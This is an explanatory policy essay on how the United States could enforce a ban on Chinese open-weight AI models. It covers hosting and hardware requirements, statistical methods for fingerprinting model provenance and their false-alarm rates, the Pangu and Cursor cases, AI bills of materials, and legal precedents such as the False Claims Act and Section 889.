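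These agreements give a regulator something to act on that a free download does not, namely a document naming both parties and regular payments from an American company to a Chinese one. The government could demand to see the agreement, forbid it or block the payments without inspecting any servers. If sanctions ruled out an agreement, a large provider could carry on without one and argue that the licence is unenforceable, but few would want to break their licence while officials were already looking at them.

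The talks could also strengthen the security case for a ban. Reuters' sources said data access and the auditing of token use were among the unsettled points. If Moonshot gets the right to check token counts, some information about American use would go to Beijing even from American servers, though perhaps only totals.

Another clause would make the largest users visible by requiring any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Products that get the model through a certified partner are exempt, and a company that wanted to hide its use would presumably ignore the requirement.

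The licence is of little help against everyone else. A small provider needs no agreement, and a bank could run the model for thousands of employees without contacting Moonshot. The exception for internal use might not apply if the bank used the model to write letters to customers, because the outputs would reach outsiders. Still, more developers may adopt such terms. Reuters' sources said that Alibaba was seeking a share of revenue from major users of its new open model.

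### Rented chips

A company that wants to avoid hosting providers can rent chips and load the weights itself. The data centre company knows who the customer is, how many chips it uses and roughly how much data goes in and out. It usually doesn't know which model the customer is running, and customers pay partly for the assurance that it won't look.

The government regulates companies that rent out chips. To follow rules like November's on remote access to advanced chips, which ABC News reported, these companies have to check their customers' identities. Tom's Hardware expects such checks to catch some American companies that try to run banned models through subsidiaries. But to enforce a rule about models, the rental companies would also need to know what their customers are computing. An American insurer renting 16 chips looks much the same to them whether it is running Kimi K3 or Llama.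 They could prohibit banned models in their contracts and investigate complaints, which would deter some customers. Beyond that, they would have to monitor customers intrusively or take their word.

### How much memory a model needs

Whether a user needs to rent computing hardware depends mostly on the size of the model. The weights must normally fit in the memory of the chips that run them. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits per weight, divided by eight.

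A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. That is too large to fit in the memory of a common kind of AI server, which has eight chips with 141 gigabytes each, or 1.13 terabytes in total. An 8-billion-parameter model at the same precision takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work with weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, according to its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). Users therefore can't shrink it to a quarter of its size, as they can a model published at 16 bits, unless they accept a much greater loss of quality. The published files exceed the 1.4 terabytes that 4 bits per weight would take, partly because MXFP4 stores an extra 8-bit number for every 32 weights. This brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The files are larger still because Moonshot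 left some parts of the model, including the attention layers, at higher precision, according to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis.

Running the model takes even more memory because the chips also have to hold the conversation. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, free software for running language models, reports that Kimi K3 "can barely fit" in a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. With the earlier B200, users need at least 16 chips. A vLLM hardware guide recommends two servers with 141-gigabyte chips.

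Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users efficiently. GMI Cloud presents this as a requirement for self-hosting, but Northflank (2026), another cloud company, notes that Moonshot has published no minimum. A single organisation that wants the model for its own staff can manage with eight chips, and Dell's catalogue on Hugging Face lists a suitable server. The server is a large purchase but an ordinary one for a big company, and owning it does not prove which model is on it.

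A much cheaper computer could in principle run Kimi K3 by reading the weights from a drive as needed. The model uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or nearly 60 gigabytes. A fast drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take around eight seconds, or somewhat less if the most-used weights stayed in memory. An answer that needed 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take most of a day. By contrast, vLLM measured 118 tokens a second on 16 recent chips, even without its main technique for speeding the model up. Kimi K3's size makes it nearly useless on cheap hardware, so businesses effectively could not run it that way.

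Many capable models are much smaller.

| Model | Weights or minimum memory at about 4 bits | What can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1,560 GB | Eight of the newest server chips, or 16 older ones |
| A.X K2 | 370 GB | Three 141 GB chips |
| DeepSeek's R1, 671 billion parameters | About 340 GB | Three 141 GB chips, or a very well equipped desktop |
| A model with 125 billion parameters | 63–70 GB | A desktop with 96 GB of memory |
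| A model with 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | A laptop |

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how little quantization can reduce a model's performance. At 8 bits A.X K2, a South Korean model, needed 646 gigabytes. At 4 bits it needed 370 and kept 99.0 percent of its average score over eleven tests, though it lost more than two points on each of two mathematics tests. The figures for the 125-billion-parameter model come from *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026), a paper on 4-bit formats, which reports that converting that model took between half an hour and an hour. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, and enthusiasts soon ran R1 on it.

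### Which models a government could keep out

The United States could close most of the commercial market for a model as large as Kimi K3. Analysts cited by Reuters expect the cost to keep most customers from running it on their own machines, so nearly all business use would go through providers that officials can identify. An order to those providers, together with a ban on paying Moonshot, would remove the model from American marketplaces and most products that depend on them. Companies with their own servers could keep using it internally. They would be relatively few and would have a lot to lose if an employee reported them, but a government that relied on orders to intermediaries would have no intermediary to order in their case.

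Far more companies could run a model like R1 without a provider, since it needs only part of one server. A hosting ban would still matter, because many customers would rather buy access than maintain a server, and some would switch to an American model to avoid the trouble. I would guess that a ban would end most of the visible use but leave a substantial amount that nobody could measure.

After the first download, people can run models that fit on a laptop without any intermediary. Large companies might well obey a ban on these models too, as many seem to have respected LLaMA's licence in 2023, but the government would depend on their obedience. A small software company could put an 8-billion-parameter Qwen derivative inside its product, and neither its cloud provider nor its customers would necessarily know.

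These boundaries will also move. Ordinary computers may gain memory, and developers keep fitting more ability into fewer parameters. Developers can also publish a large model together with small models trained to imitate it. The smallest distilled model that DeepSeek released with R1 has 1.5 billion parameters and takes up less than a gigabyte at 4 bits.

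## Testing whether a product runs on a banned model

A software company that builds a Qwen derivative into its product doesn't have to tell anyone, and it may not know the model's origin if it bought the model under another name. Somebody has to recognise the model from its files or behaviour before officials can penalise the company or a model hub can take down a renamed copy.

Researchers call this provenance testing. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, frame it as a yes-or-no question about a base model B, here the banned one, and a suspect model S. Did somebody make S by altering B, or train it independently? Most methods reduce the comparison to a similarity score and answer yes when

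s(B, S) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the tester chooses. The detection rate is the share of real derivatives that reach the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of unrelated models that reach it. Lowering the threshold raises both. (Whether the law covers a given derivative is a separate question.)

File hashes can't provide such a score, because even the smallest change to a file produces a completely different hash. The hash of a lightly quantized copy of Kimi K3 is therefore no closer to the original's than the hash of an unrelated file. A match is still nearly perfect proof of an unaltered copy, so it makes sense to check for one first. To find altered copies, testers need a fingerprint, a trait that survives the alterations.

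### Comparing weights

A tester who has the files of both models can compare their weights position by position. This works after light fine-tuning, but a developer can reorder a network's internal units without changing its answers, and then the positions no longer correspond. Newer methods remove such differences before comparing the weights.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start with the embeddings, a table in which a model stores a list of d numbers for each token. They calculate the rotation that best lines up one model's table with the other's, using only tokens that both models have. They then look for the reordering of the d positions that comes closest to this rotation. The score T measures how close it comes and cannot exceed d. From T they estimate the probability that chance alone would produce such a good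 fit:

p = d! × exp(−T²/2)

For two unrelated models and any single reordering, T is roughly a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The factor d! accounts for the method's search through every possible reordering. If d is 4,096, the formula gives a value above 1 at T = 240, which is no evidence that the models are related. At T = 250 it gives less than one in 10<sup>500</sup>. A true derivative can have a T in the thousands.

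*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) also calculates probabilities of this kind, though they are exact only under certain assumptions about how developers trained the models. Its tests correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models. Both papers count two models as related if their training started from the same random numbers, even if neither developer used the other's finished weights. A tiny probability therefore rules out coincidence but doesn't show who copied whom.

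*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the difference between two models as an angle. The angle is 0 for models that are identical apart from harmless reordering, and close to 1.57 (a right angle, in radians) for models with no common ancestry. In tests on a small Qwen model, 100 steps of fine-tuning produced an angle of 0.02. Quantization produced angles of 0.02 at 8 bits, 0.26 at 4 bits, and 0.53 at 3 bits. An equal merge of two versions of the model was about 0.14 from each. All these angles are far from a right angle, so ordinary alterations don't hide a model from this test.

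Spanner detected 58 of 60 related pairs with its threshold set for 1 percent false positives. The test had 90 unrelated pairs, and 1 percent of 90 is less than one pair, so this setting means that no unrelated pair reached the threshold. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true false positive rate could still be about 3 percent.

One of the two misses was probably a mistake in the test set. The set lists an Nvidia reasoning model as a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's documentation lists a small DeepSeek model as its parent. Ritch also found several models on Hugging Face whose stated parents may be wrong. If researchers who assemble test sets misidentify a model's parent, an official who relies on the model's description page will too.

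A hub can compare models at little cost. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with each other takes about 17 hours and $30 of computing, not counting download time. Hugging Face already has the files, so it could look for renamed copies of a banned model this way without asking anyone.

### Comparing internal activity

A tester who can run both models can also compare their internal workings. Each layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes an altered list to the next layer. With older methods such as REEF, the tester gives both models the same texts and measures how similar their hidden states are.

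*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that similar internal representations are weak evidence that two models are related. The researchers compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from seven model families, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. At its usual threshold of 0.5, REEF flagged all 672 unrelated pairs as related. Part of the problem is that its similarity measure can give high scores when there are few samples and many dimensions. Under those conditions, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976. But unrelated models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 after the researchers corrected for this. Models trained on similar text seem to represent it in similar ways.

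Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, looks at how the hidden state changes on its way through the model. If h<sub>l</sub> is the state that enters layer l, the relative size of that layer's change is

ρ<sub>l</sub> = |h<sub>l+1</sub> − h<sub>l</sub>| / |h<sub>l</sub>|

For each of 200 short texts, the method records at every layer this value, its change from the previous layer, and the total distance the state has moved since the start. It then standardises the three measurements and calculates how closely the two models' patterns agree on average across texts and layers. An average of 0.5 or more counts as a match.

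TrFP detected all 98 related pairs and flagged none of the 672 unrelated ones. The average similarity between a model and its derivatives was above 0.99 after fine-tuning, 0.91 after pruning (removing parts of the network), 0.88 after quantization and 0.81 after merging. Heavy retraining lowers the similarity scores of some weight-based methods much more. One older method gave a similarity of only 0.02 between Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens.

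The perfect score on 672 pairs is limited evidence, because the pairs reuse the same 56 models and a new model family might behave differently. The method also needs access to the model's layers, so in practice whoever has the files must cooperate. Its main use would be to check a suspect model that has been pruned or retrained so heavily that comparing the weights gives no clear answer.

### Comparing answers

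Most products show outsiders only text, so the tester has to ask questions and compare the answers with those of the banned model, which anyone can download and study at length.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice questions and look for shared mistakes. From 3,000 questions they select 40 on which the source model confidently picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely picks, and keeps picking it when the options appear in a different order. They put each question to the suspect four times with the options rearranged. The score is

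A = (answers that match the source model's choice) / (40 × 4)

In one illustration, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B made the same choice as its parent model on 39 of 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a separately trained model from the same company, matched that parent on 10, the number expected from random guessing.

Stemma detected 87.8 percent of related pairs in a test of 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, with a 1 percent false positive rate. In a second test, which ran models under various instructions and settings, it detected 93.5 percent. This matters because companies nearly always add their own instructions when they build a model into a product.

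Hu and colleagues' method, LLMPrint, searches for prompts that make the base model almost equally likely to choose either of two words, then checks which word the suspect model chooses. The suspect counts as a derivative if its score exceeds τ = μ + zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of models known to be unrelated, and z controls how strict the test is. In a test on 693 variants of five base models, using only the text of their answers, LLMPrint detected between 81 and 98 percent of derivatives, with false positive rates of up to 1.5 percent. The derivatives it missed were mostly models whose general ability had dropped sharply.

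| Method | What the tester needs | Test set | Derivatives detected | Unrelated pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner (weights) | The files of both models | 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs | 97% | At most 1% |
| TrFP (internal activity) | Both models running, with access to their layers | 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs | 100% | 0% |
| Stemma (answers) | 160 answers from the product | 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs | 88% | 1% |
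| LLMPrint (answers) | About 30,000 answers from the product | 693 variants of five base models | 81–98% | 0–1.5% |

These figures all come from the teams that invented the methods, and they can change greatly when others run the tests. When Zhang and colleagues ran LLMPrint on their own set of models, it detected 7 percent of derivatives at a 1 percent false positive rate. Three other methods that compare answers detected between 10 and 19 percent. Much of the gap came from formatting, because the testers had built the fingerprints with plain text, while many of the suspect models received questions in a chat format. When every model received plain text, the best rival method detected 82 percent and Stemma detected 90 percent. An investigator usually can't see which format a commercial product uses.

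Testing real products would raise further problems. A parcel company's chatbot, restricted to questions about deliveries, may refuse a multiple-choice question on anatomy, and a product may send different requests to different models. The 30,000 answers that LLMPrint needs would also stand out in a small company's logs. A company that knew the exact test questions could train its model to answer them differently, so officials would have to keep the questions secret and replace them occasionally. Hu and colleagues found that evasion was much less successful when the evader knew the method but not the prompts. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Stemma against deliberate evasion.

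### Why distillation is harder to prove

If an American company trains its own model on answers it collected from DeepSeek's R1, no weights pass between the two. A comparison of weights should therefore find nothing, and Ritch says that Spanner cannot detect distillation alone. Spanner's second miss in the test of 60 related pairs was Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by pruning a larger Llama model and then distilling into it for a long time. The angle between the two was 1.565, almost exactly what one would expect for unrelated models. Long enough distillation can apparently hide the relationship even when one model's weights came from the other.

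Comparing answers may show that a product resembles R1, but not why. The company could have copied R1's weights or trained on R1's answers, but it could also have bought the same training examples as DeepSeek or used web pages that happened to contain R1's output. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. Ritch found that unrelated models from the same laboratory behave alike, so PhyloLM, a method that compares outputs, places them closer together than unrelated models from different laboratories.

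A tester who can compare both the weights and the answers of two models may find that the weights are unrelated but the answers are very similar, which suggests imitation or shared training data. To tell which, the tester needs evidence from outside the models, such as logs of who sent queries to whom. OpenAI and Anthropic have such logs for their own services. But if a company generated its training examples by running R1 on its own machines, no one outside the company, including DeepSeek, has a record of it.

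Developers can make distillation easier to prove by marking a model before they release it. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their conclusions on a chosen subject, such as medical diagnosis, using a secret set of sentence structures. Other models trained on those answers learned to use the same structures, even when only 5 percent of their distillation data concerned that subject. An American laboratory could use such a mark to show that a Chinese company had distilled its model. Officials could use one against American users of Kimi only if Moonshot planted the mark and told them the secret.

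### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

Huawei published the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on June 30, 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub that accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The case is an example of what happens when the accused company denies a fingerprint match, though it didn't involve a ban.

In the paper, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use a very simple statistic. Each layer of a language model contains four attention matrices, blocks of weights that determine how tokens influence each other. For each matrix the researchers calculate the standard deviation σ of its weights, which measures how widely they are spread. This gives one sequence of values per type of matrix, running from the first layer to the last. They then calculate the correlation between the two models'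 sequences:

r = corr(σ<sub>A,1</sub> … σ<sub>A,L</sub> ; σ<sub>B,1</sub> … σ<sub>B,L</sub>)

The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models in the study scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The accusers also checked the statistic on models whose origins were known. An Nvidia model fine-tuned from Llama had almost the same curves as its parent. So did a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly converted from an ordinary design into a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each token. The accusers claimed that Huawei had secretly made the same kind of conversion.

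A second piece of evidence was that Huawei's published code still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to Zhang (2025) on the news site TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. It said it had developed Pangu independently and had not simply trained another company's model further, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). The lab did say that the developers had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, as Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. That reasonably explains the copyright notice, because a developer can use Alibaba's code to define a network and still train its own weights from scratch, but it doesn't explain the correlation.

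The correlation also has weaknesses. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to show how often unrelated models score above 0.9. Each correlation uses one value per layer, and if neighbouring layers have similar values, two smooth curves can resemble each other by chance. Yoon and colleagues write that the patterns reflect a model's architecture as well as its training history, so two companies that chose similar designs might get similar curves.

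Later tests of the statistic gave mixed results. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) included it in *Who Built This Model?*, a study of more than 110 model pairs. Scores for independently trained models overlapped substantially with scores for models from the same series, such as two sizes of Qwen2.5. (They rescaled the scores, which therefore aren't directly comparable with 0.927.) But when Zhang and Goldstein ran the statistic on LeaFBench, a public set of test models, it detected 99.2 percent of derivatives at a 1 percent false positive rate.

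Both results can be right. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes the spread of the weights, so direct derivatives score extremely high and are easy to recognise. A somewhat lower score is harder to interpret. If the accusers are right, Pangu is an unusual derivative, because Huawei reported training it on 13 trillion tokens. A correlation of 0.927 is a good reason to investigate but a poor basis for a verdict. Outsiders can apply stricter tests because both models' weights are public, and Huawei could support its denial with training logs and early versions of the model.

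A court would also want to question the accusers. The paper lists six authors, but Zhang describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy is still available, according to The Decoder.

### How many alarms would be right

Even a test with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if few products use the banned model. If a share u of products use it, and the test has detection rate d and false positive rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

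d × u / (d × u + f × (1 − u))

Suppose officials test 10,000 products with a method that detects 95 percent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 percent of other models.

| | 500 products use the model | 50 products use the model |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 475 | 47.5 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 83% | 32% |

As more companies complied with a ban, a larger share of the test's alarms would fall on innocent companies, even though the test itself had not changed. Officials could reduce the problem by testing only products they already had some reason to suspect.

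In the second column, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 4,000 for 95 percent of alarms to be right. To show that a method's rate was that low, researchers would need to run it on about 12,000 independent pairs of unrelated models with no false alarms. Stemma's second test, the larger of its two, had 1,092 unrelated pairs, many of which involve the same models.

A longer list of banned models makes a false match more likely. If a tester compares one innocent product with 50 banned models, and each comparison has an independent 1 percent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 39 percent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that considers all the candidates together and tests whether any is unusually close to the suspect. In tests with two true ancestors among 50 candidates,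 the method found both in 96 percent of cases and named 2.1 models on average. The models in that benchmark had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than R1 or Kimi K3. The method's formal guarantee limits the chance of missing a true ancestor, but a company facing a fine would care more about the chance of a false accusation.

### What a penalty would need

For a civil penalty, an American agency usually has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An alarm that is right 32 percent of the time meets neither standard. One that is right 83 percent of the time nominally meets the first, but an agency that fined every company it flagged would punish one innocent company for every five guilty ones.

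Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use Stemma's scores as the sole basis for enforcement, and Qiu and colleagues describe provenance tests as a screening step before closer checks. If a product fails a test that compares answers, that could reasonably justify a demand for the model's files. If a second test had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, 98 percent of the products that failed both would be real violations, even with only 50 violators in 10,000. Comparing the weights would be a much better second test than comparing answers again, because a product trained on the banned model's outputs could fail both answer tests, so their mistakes would not be independent.

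The comparison would also have to rule out the possibility that the product runs on a lawful model related to the banned one. DeepSeek made one of its R1 models from Meta's Llama, so any other product built on the same Llama model would resemble it too. The agency would need to show that the product's model is closer to DeepSeek's version than to Meta's. Ritch's test on a Qwen model suggests this is possible in principle. When he joined layers from two versions of the model, the result was 0.16 from the version that had supplied the embeddings and half the layers, and 0.24 from the other. But a tester who compared the product only with models on the banned list would miss the possibility that it was lawfully built on Llama.

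A federal judge would first decide whether to admit the test as evidence. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges consider whether others have tested and reviewed a method, whether it has a known error rate and whether experts generally accept it. An agency would have a stronger case if it had chosen the method and threshold before testing the product and had published error rates from an independent laboratory. It would also have to show that the files it examined were the ones the company ran, perhaps by checking that they gave the same answers as the live product.

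These methods all require the investigator to have either the model's files or a way to send it questions. If an insurer runs Kimi K3 for its own staff on its own server with no outside connection, the investigator has neither and cannot test the server remotely, however accurate the methods become. The government would first have to learn from an employee, a supplier or the company's records that the server exists, and then gain access to it.

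## Records, declarations and audits

In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. A developer known as Fynn found this out within hours, without fingerprinting the model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a small program that displays each outgoing request. One request contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast".

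The previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor quickly blocked it again. By then more than two million people had seen Fynn's post, which advised, "At least rename the model ID." An executive confirmed the connection to Kimi K2.5, and a co-founder, Aman Sanger, said that not disclosing it had been a mistake. Cursor promised to name the base model next time. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model, which the company trained further on a large dataset consisting mostly of code.

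In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting provider Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. So at least two American companies had known about the Chinese base model, but Cursor's customers had not. Record-keeping rules are meant to get this information from the seller, so that nobody has to rely on a carelessly chosen file name to find it.

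### Lists of ingredients

The software industry already has a record of this kind, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a program, including those from other people. SBOMs became popular with governments after December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component inside thousands of products. Many organisations spent weeks working out whether their software contained Log4j, while a company with complete SBOMs could search them for it.

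An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets to the components listed in a software bill of materials (SBOM). The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both hold this information in machine-readable form. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023 and SPDX did so in 2024. Only a contract or a law can make a supplier fill in a particular field, and governments have not agreed on which fields to require. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) note in *Driving AI Transparency* that the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published 48 "minimum elements" for AI and stated in the same document that none was mandatory.

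Three of the fields Friedman and Leiserson propose matter most for a ban. The *supplier* is whoever provided the model, the *origin* is the organisation that first created, trained or published it, and the *lineage* is the model or models it was derived from. For a business that buys Composer 2, the supplier is Anysphere and the lineage is Kimi K2.5. The origin is debatable. Cursor says that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, so its own training used roughly three times as much as Moonshot's. Anysphere would count as the provider under the European Commission's guidelines, because that ratio is far above their one-third threshold. An inventory that recorded only the legally responsible developer would therefore omit Moonshot.

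Lineage is also one of the harder fields to complete. Friedman and Leiserson warn that it may be difficult to document after extensive retraining or merging, and that many large developers treat it as a trade secret. They want suppliers to record a missing answer as a "known unknown" instead of leaving it blank. Their list has a country-of-origin field for datasets but none for models, so officials enforcing a ban on Chinese models would have to look up each developer in the lineage.

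Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, and he and Leiserson advocate AIBOMs. Their draft law gives officials 540 days to settle the fields and another 180 to write them into purchasing rules. That is almost two years, while Moonshot went from Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K3 in about six months. Friedman and Leiserson also accept that an inventory describes what a product contains, not what it does at a given moment. If a product chooses among several models for each request, its AIBOM can list them all, but a customer couldn't use it to find out which model had answered.

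### Signatures and labels on model hubs

An AIBOM is only a statement by whoever wrote it. Cryptographic signing gives firmer proof of a narrower fact. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models. In simplified form, the developer computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes with the file names, and signs the list with a secret key:

manifest = (name<sub>1</sub>, H(file<sub>1</sub>)), …, (name<sub>n</sub>, H(file<sub>n</sub>))

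signature = Sign(secret key, manifest)

A user recomputes the files' hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one weight has changed, so a successful check shows that the files are the ones the holder of the secret key signed.

A publisher's signature would let a bank that downloads Kimi K3 from a mirror check that nobody has tampered with it. It would not help much with a ban, because it proves who published the files, not what the publisher trained them from. Anysphere could sign Composer 2 with its own key, and the signature would be valid. Quantizing a signed model breaks the original signature, but whoever quantized it can sign the new files.

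A signed record could be stronger if the company that runs the training computers signed it. A cloud service could log and sign the hashes of the weights that went into a fine-tuning job and the weights that came out. The log would link a derivative to its parent, and it would be as reliable as the cloud service that signed it. But a developer that wanted to hide the parent could fine-tune it on its own chips.

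Model hubs offer a simpler label. On Hugging Face, whoever uploads a model can fill in a "base model" field and state whether the upload is a fine-tune, a quantized copy, an adapter (a small add-on file of extra weights) or a merge. The hub uses these entries to draw family trees, which are useful to researchers, but uploaders can leave the entries out. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined about 75,000 models that were on the site in late 2022. Fewer than half had a description page, though those that did accounted for about 90 percent of downloads. The study measured documentation in general, before the family trees existed, so it is only a rough guide to how often people name the base model today. Entries can also be wrong, as Ritch found when he compared the weights of several models with those of their stated parents.

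| Record | Who makes it | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBOM | The seller | What the seller stated about the product's models | Whether the statement is true |
| Signature on a model | The publisher | Who signed the files, and that nobody has changed them since | Which model the publisher started from |
| Signed training log | The company running the computers | Which weights went in and came out | Training done elsewhere |
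| Base-model field | The uploader | Which parent the uploader named | Missing or false entries, and models nobody uploads |

### What a false declaration costs

A government can back up such records by requiring suppliers to certify them. Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with a duty to keep an inventory and answer questions about it, because officials can impose this before anyone agrees on a standard AIBOM. They concede that the scheme would rely on suppliers' own word, and they name contract law and the False Claims Act as the main safeguards.

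The False Claims Act of 1863 applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or a false statement that matters to such a claim. Violators owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim, which in 2025 was $14,308 to $28,619. A contractor who knowingly made a false certification that its chatbot contained no DeepSeek model, and then sent 24 monthly invoices, could owe up to about $687,000 in per-claim penalties alone.

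The government's loss might be small, because courts often deduct the value of what the government received, and a chatbot built on a banned model may work well. Officials would reply that a product they were forbidden to buy was worth nothing to them. The false statement must also be material, meaning it could have affected the decision to pay. The Supreme Court said in 2016 that if the government keeps paying despite knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence the violation was not material. An agency that tolerated Qwen in one contractor's product would therefore find it harder to sue another contractor for using it.

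"Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge, so a contractor can't protect itself by refusing to ask which model its software uses. If it asked and the supplier gave a plausible false answer, the contractor would probably not be liable. The supplier might be, because the act also covers people who cause someone else to make a false claim. Before Fynn's discovery, a contractor who used Composer 2 could have certified in good faith that it used no Chinese model.

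The act's most useful feature for enforcing a ban on hidden software is that private people can sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. Whistleblowers filed 979 such suits in the 2024 fiscal year, and suits of this type produced more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion the government recovered. (A federal judge in Florida ruled in September 2024 that these private suits are unconstitutional, and the whistleblower in that case appealed.)

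The act applies only to claims for government money, so it does not cover a company that sells only to private customers. It can therefore support a procurement ban but not a general use ban. A separate criminal law punishes false statements to federal agencies with up to five years in prison. If a hosting ban required cloud companies to file declarations with the Commerce Department, that law would cover false statements in them.

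### Section 889

The closest precedent for a ban enforced by declaration is Section 889 of the defence authorization act Congress passed in August 2018. It covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE and certain equipment from three other Chinese companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. From August 2019, agencies could not buy this equipment. From August 2020, they also could not sign contracts with companies that used it as a substantial or essential part of any system, even for work unrelated to the government. Section 1532, the ban on DeepSeek at the Pentagon, does not go that far.

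Contractors must declare whether they use the equipment, and must report any they find during a contract within one business day. Before declaring, they must make a "reasonable inquiry", which the purchasing rules define as a search for information the company already has. Under the rules, the inquiry need not include an internal or outside audit. A company whose files contain nothing about the maker of its cameras can therefore truthfully declare that it found none of the equipment.

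When the government issued the part of the rule about contractors' own use in 2020, it still estimated that compliance would cost more than $10 billion in the first year, much of it for learning the rule and checking equipment. The Pentagon obtained a temporary waiver for low-risk purchases because some suppliers could not comply in time.

No reliable figure exists for how many contractors complied, because the main source of data is the declarations, which may be false. Known failures give some idea of what goes wrong. In 2021 journalists at TechCrunch and the trade publication IPVM found in purchase records that at least three federal agencies had bought Lorex cameras, evidently without realizing that Dahua then owned the brand. In 2019 prosecutors charged Aventura, a New York company, with selling Chinese equipment to the government as American-made. One clue was a body camera at an Air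 Force base that displayed Chinese characters on its screen.

Both failures would be easier to repeat with models. A buyer can trace a Lorex camera to Dahua through public ownership records, and an engineer can open it and inspect the parts. A renamed Qwen derivative may come from an American company with no Chinese owner, and its weights carry no visible mark of their origin.

### Replacing Huawei

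Section 889 did not pay anybody to remove equipment, but a second programme, known as "rip and replace", paid small telephone and internet companies to do so. The programme's history is relevant to the House chairmen's argument for acting early against Chinese models.

In their November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China note that Congress's own intelligence committee warned it about Huawei and ZTE in 2012. Small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked. In September 2020 the Federal Communications Commission estimated that replacing it would cost about $1.8 billion, and that December Congress provided $1.9 billion. Carriers then asked for $5.6 billion. The commission approved nearly $5 billion of this but could pay only about 40 percent of each approved claim. Congress did not authorise the remaining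 $3.08 billion until December 2024. In the meantime, many carriers delayed the work or left it half done, and some warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks.

The programme had one advantage as a way of finding equipment, in that the offer of reimbursement gave carriers a reason to be honest. Carriers had to report to the commission whether they had any of the equipment, and those that wanted reimbursement had to list it in detail. None of the current proposals on Chinese models includes a similar offer.

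The chairmen argue that models could be worse than Huawei's equipment because people can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. This is a good argument that models are harder to detect, but removing them requires no work on radio masts and seems to take less time. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that removing one embedded in a larger system would take up to six months. Some companies may rely on such models more than DoorDash does, but the evidence in the report suggests that a well-staffed company would need months, whereas rural carriers needed years to remove Huawei's equipment.

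### What the House inquiry found

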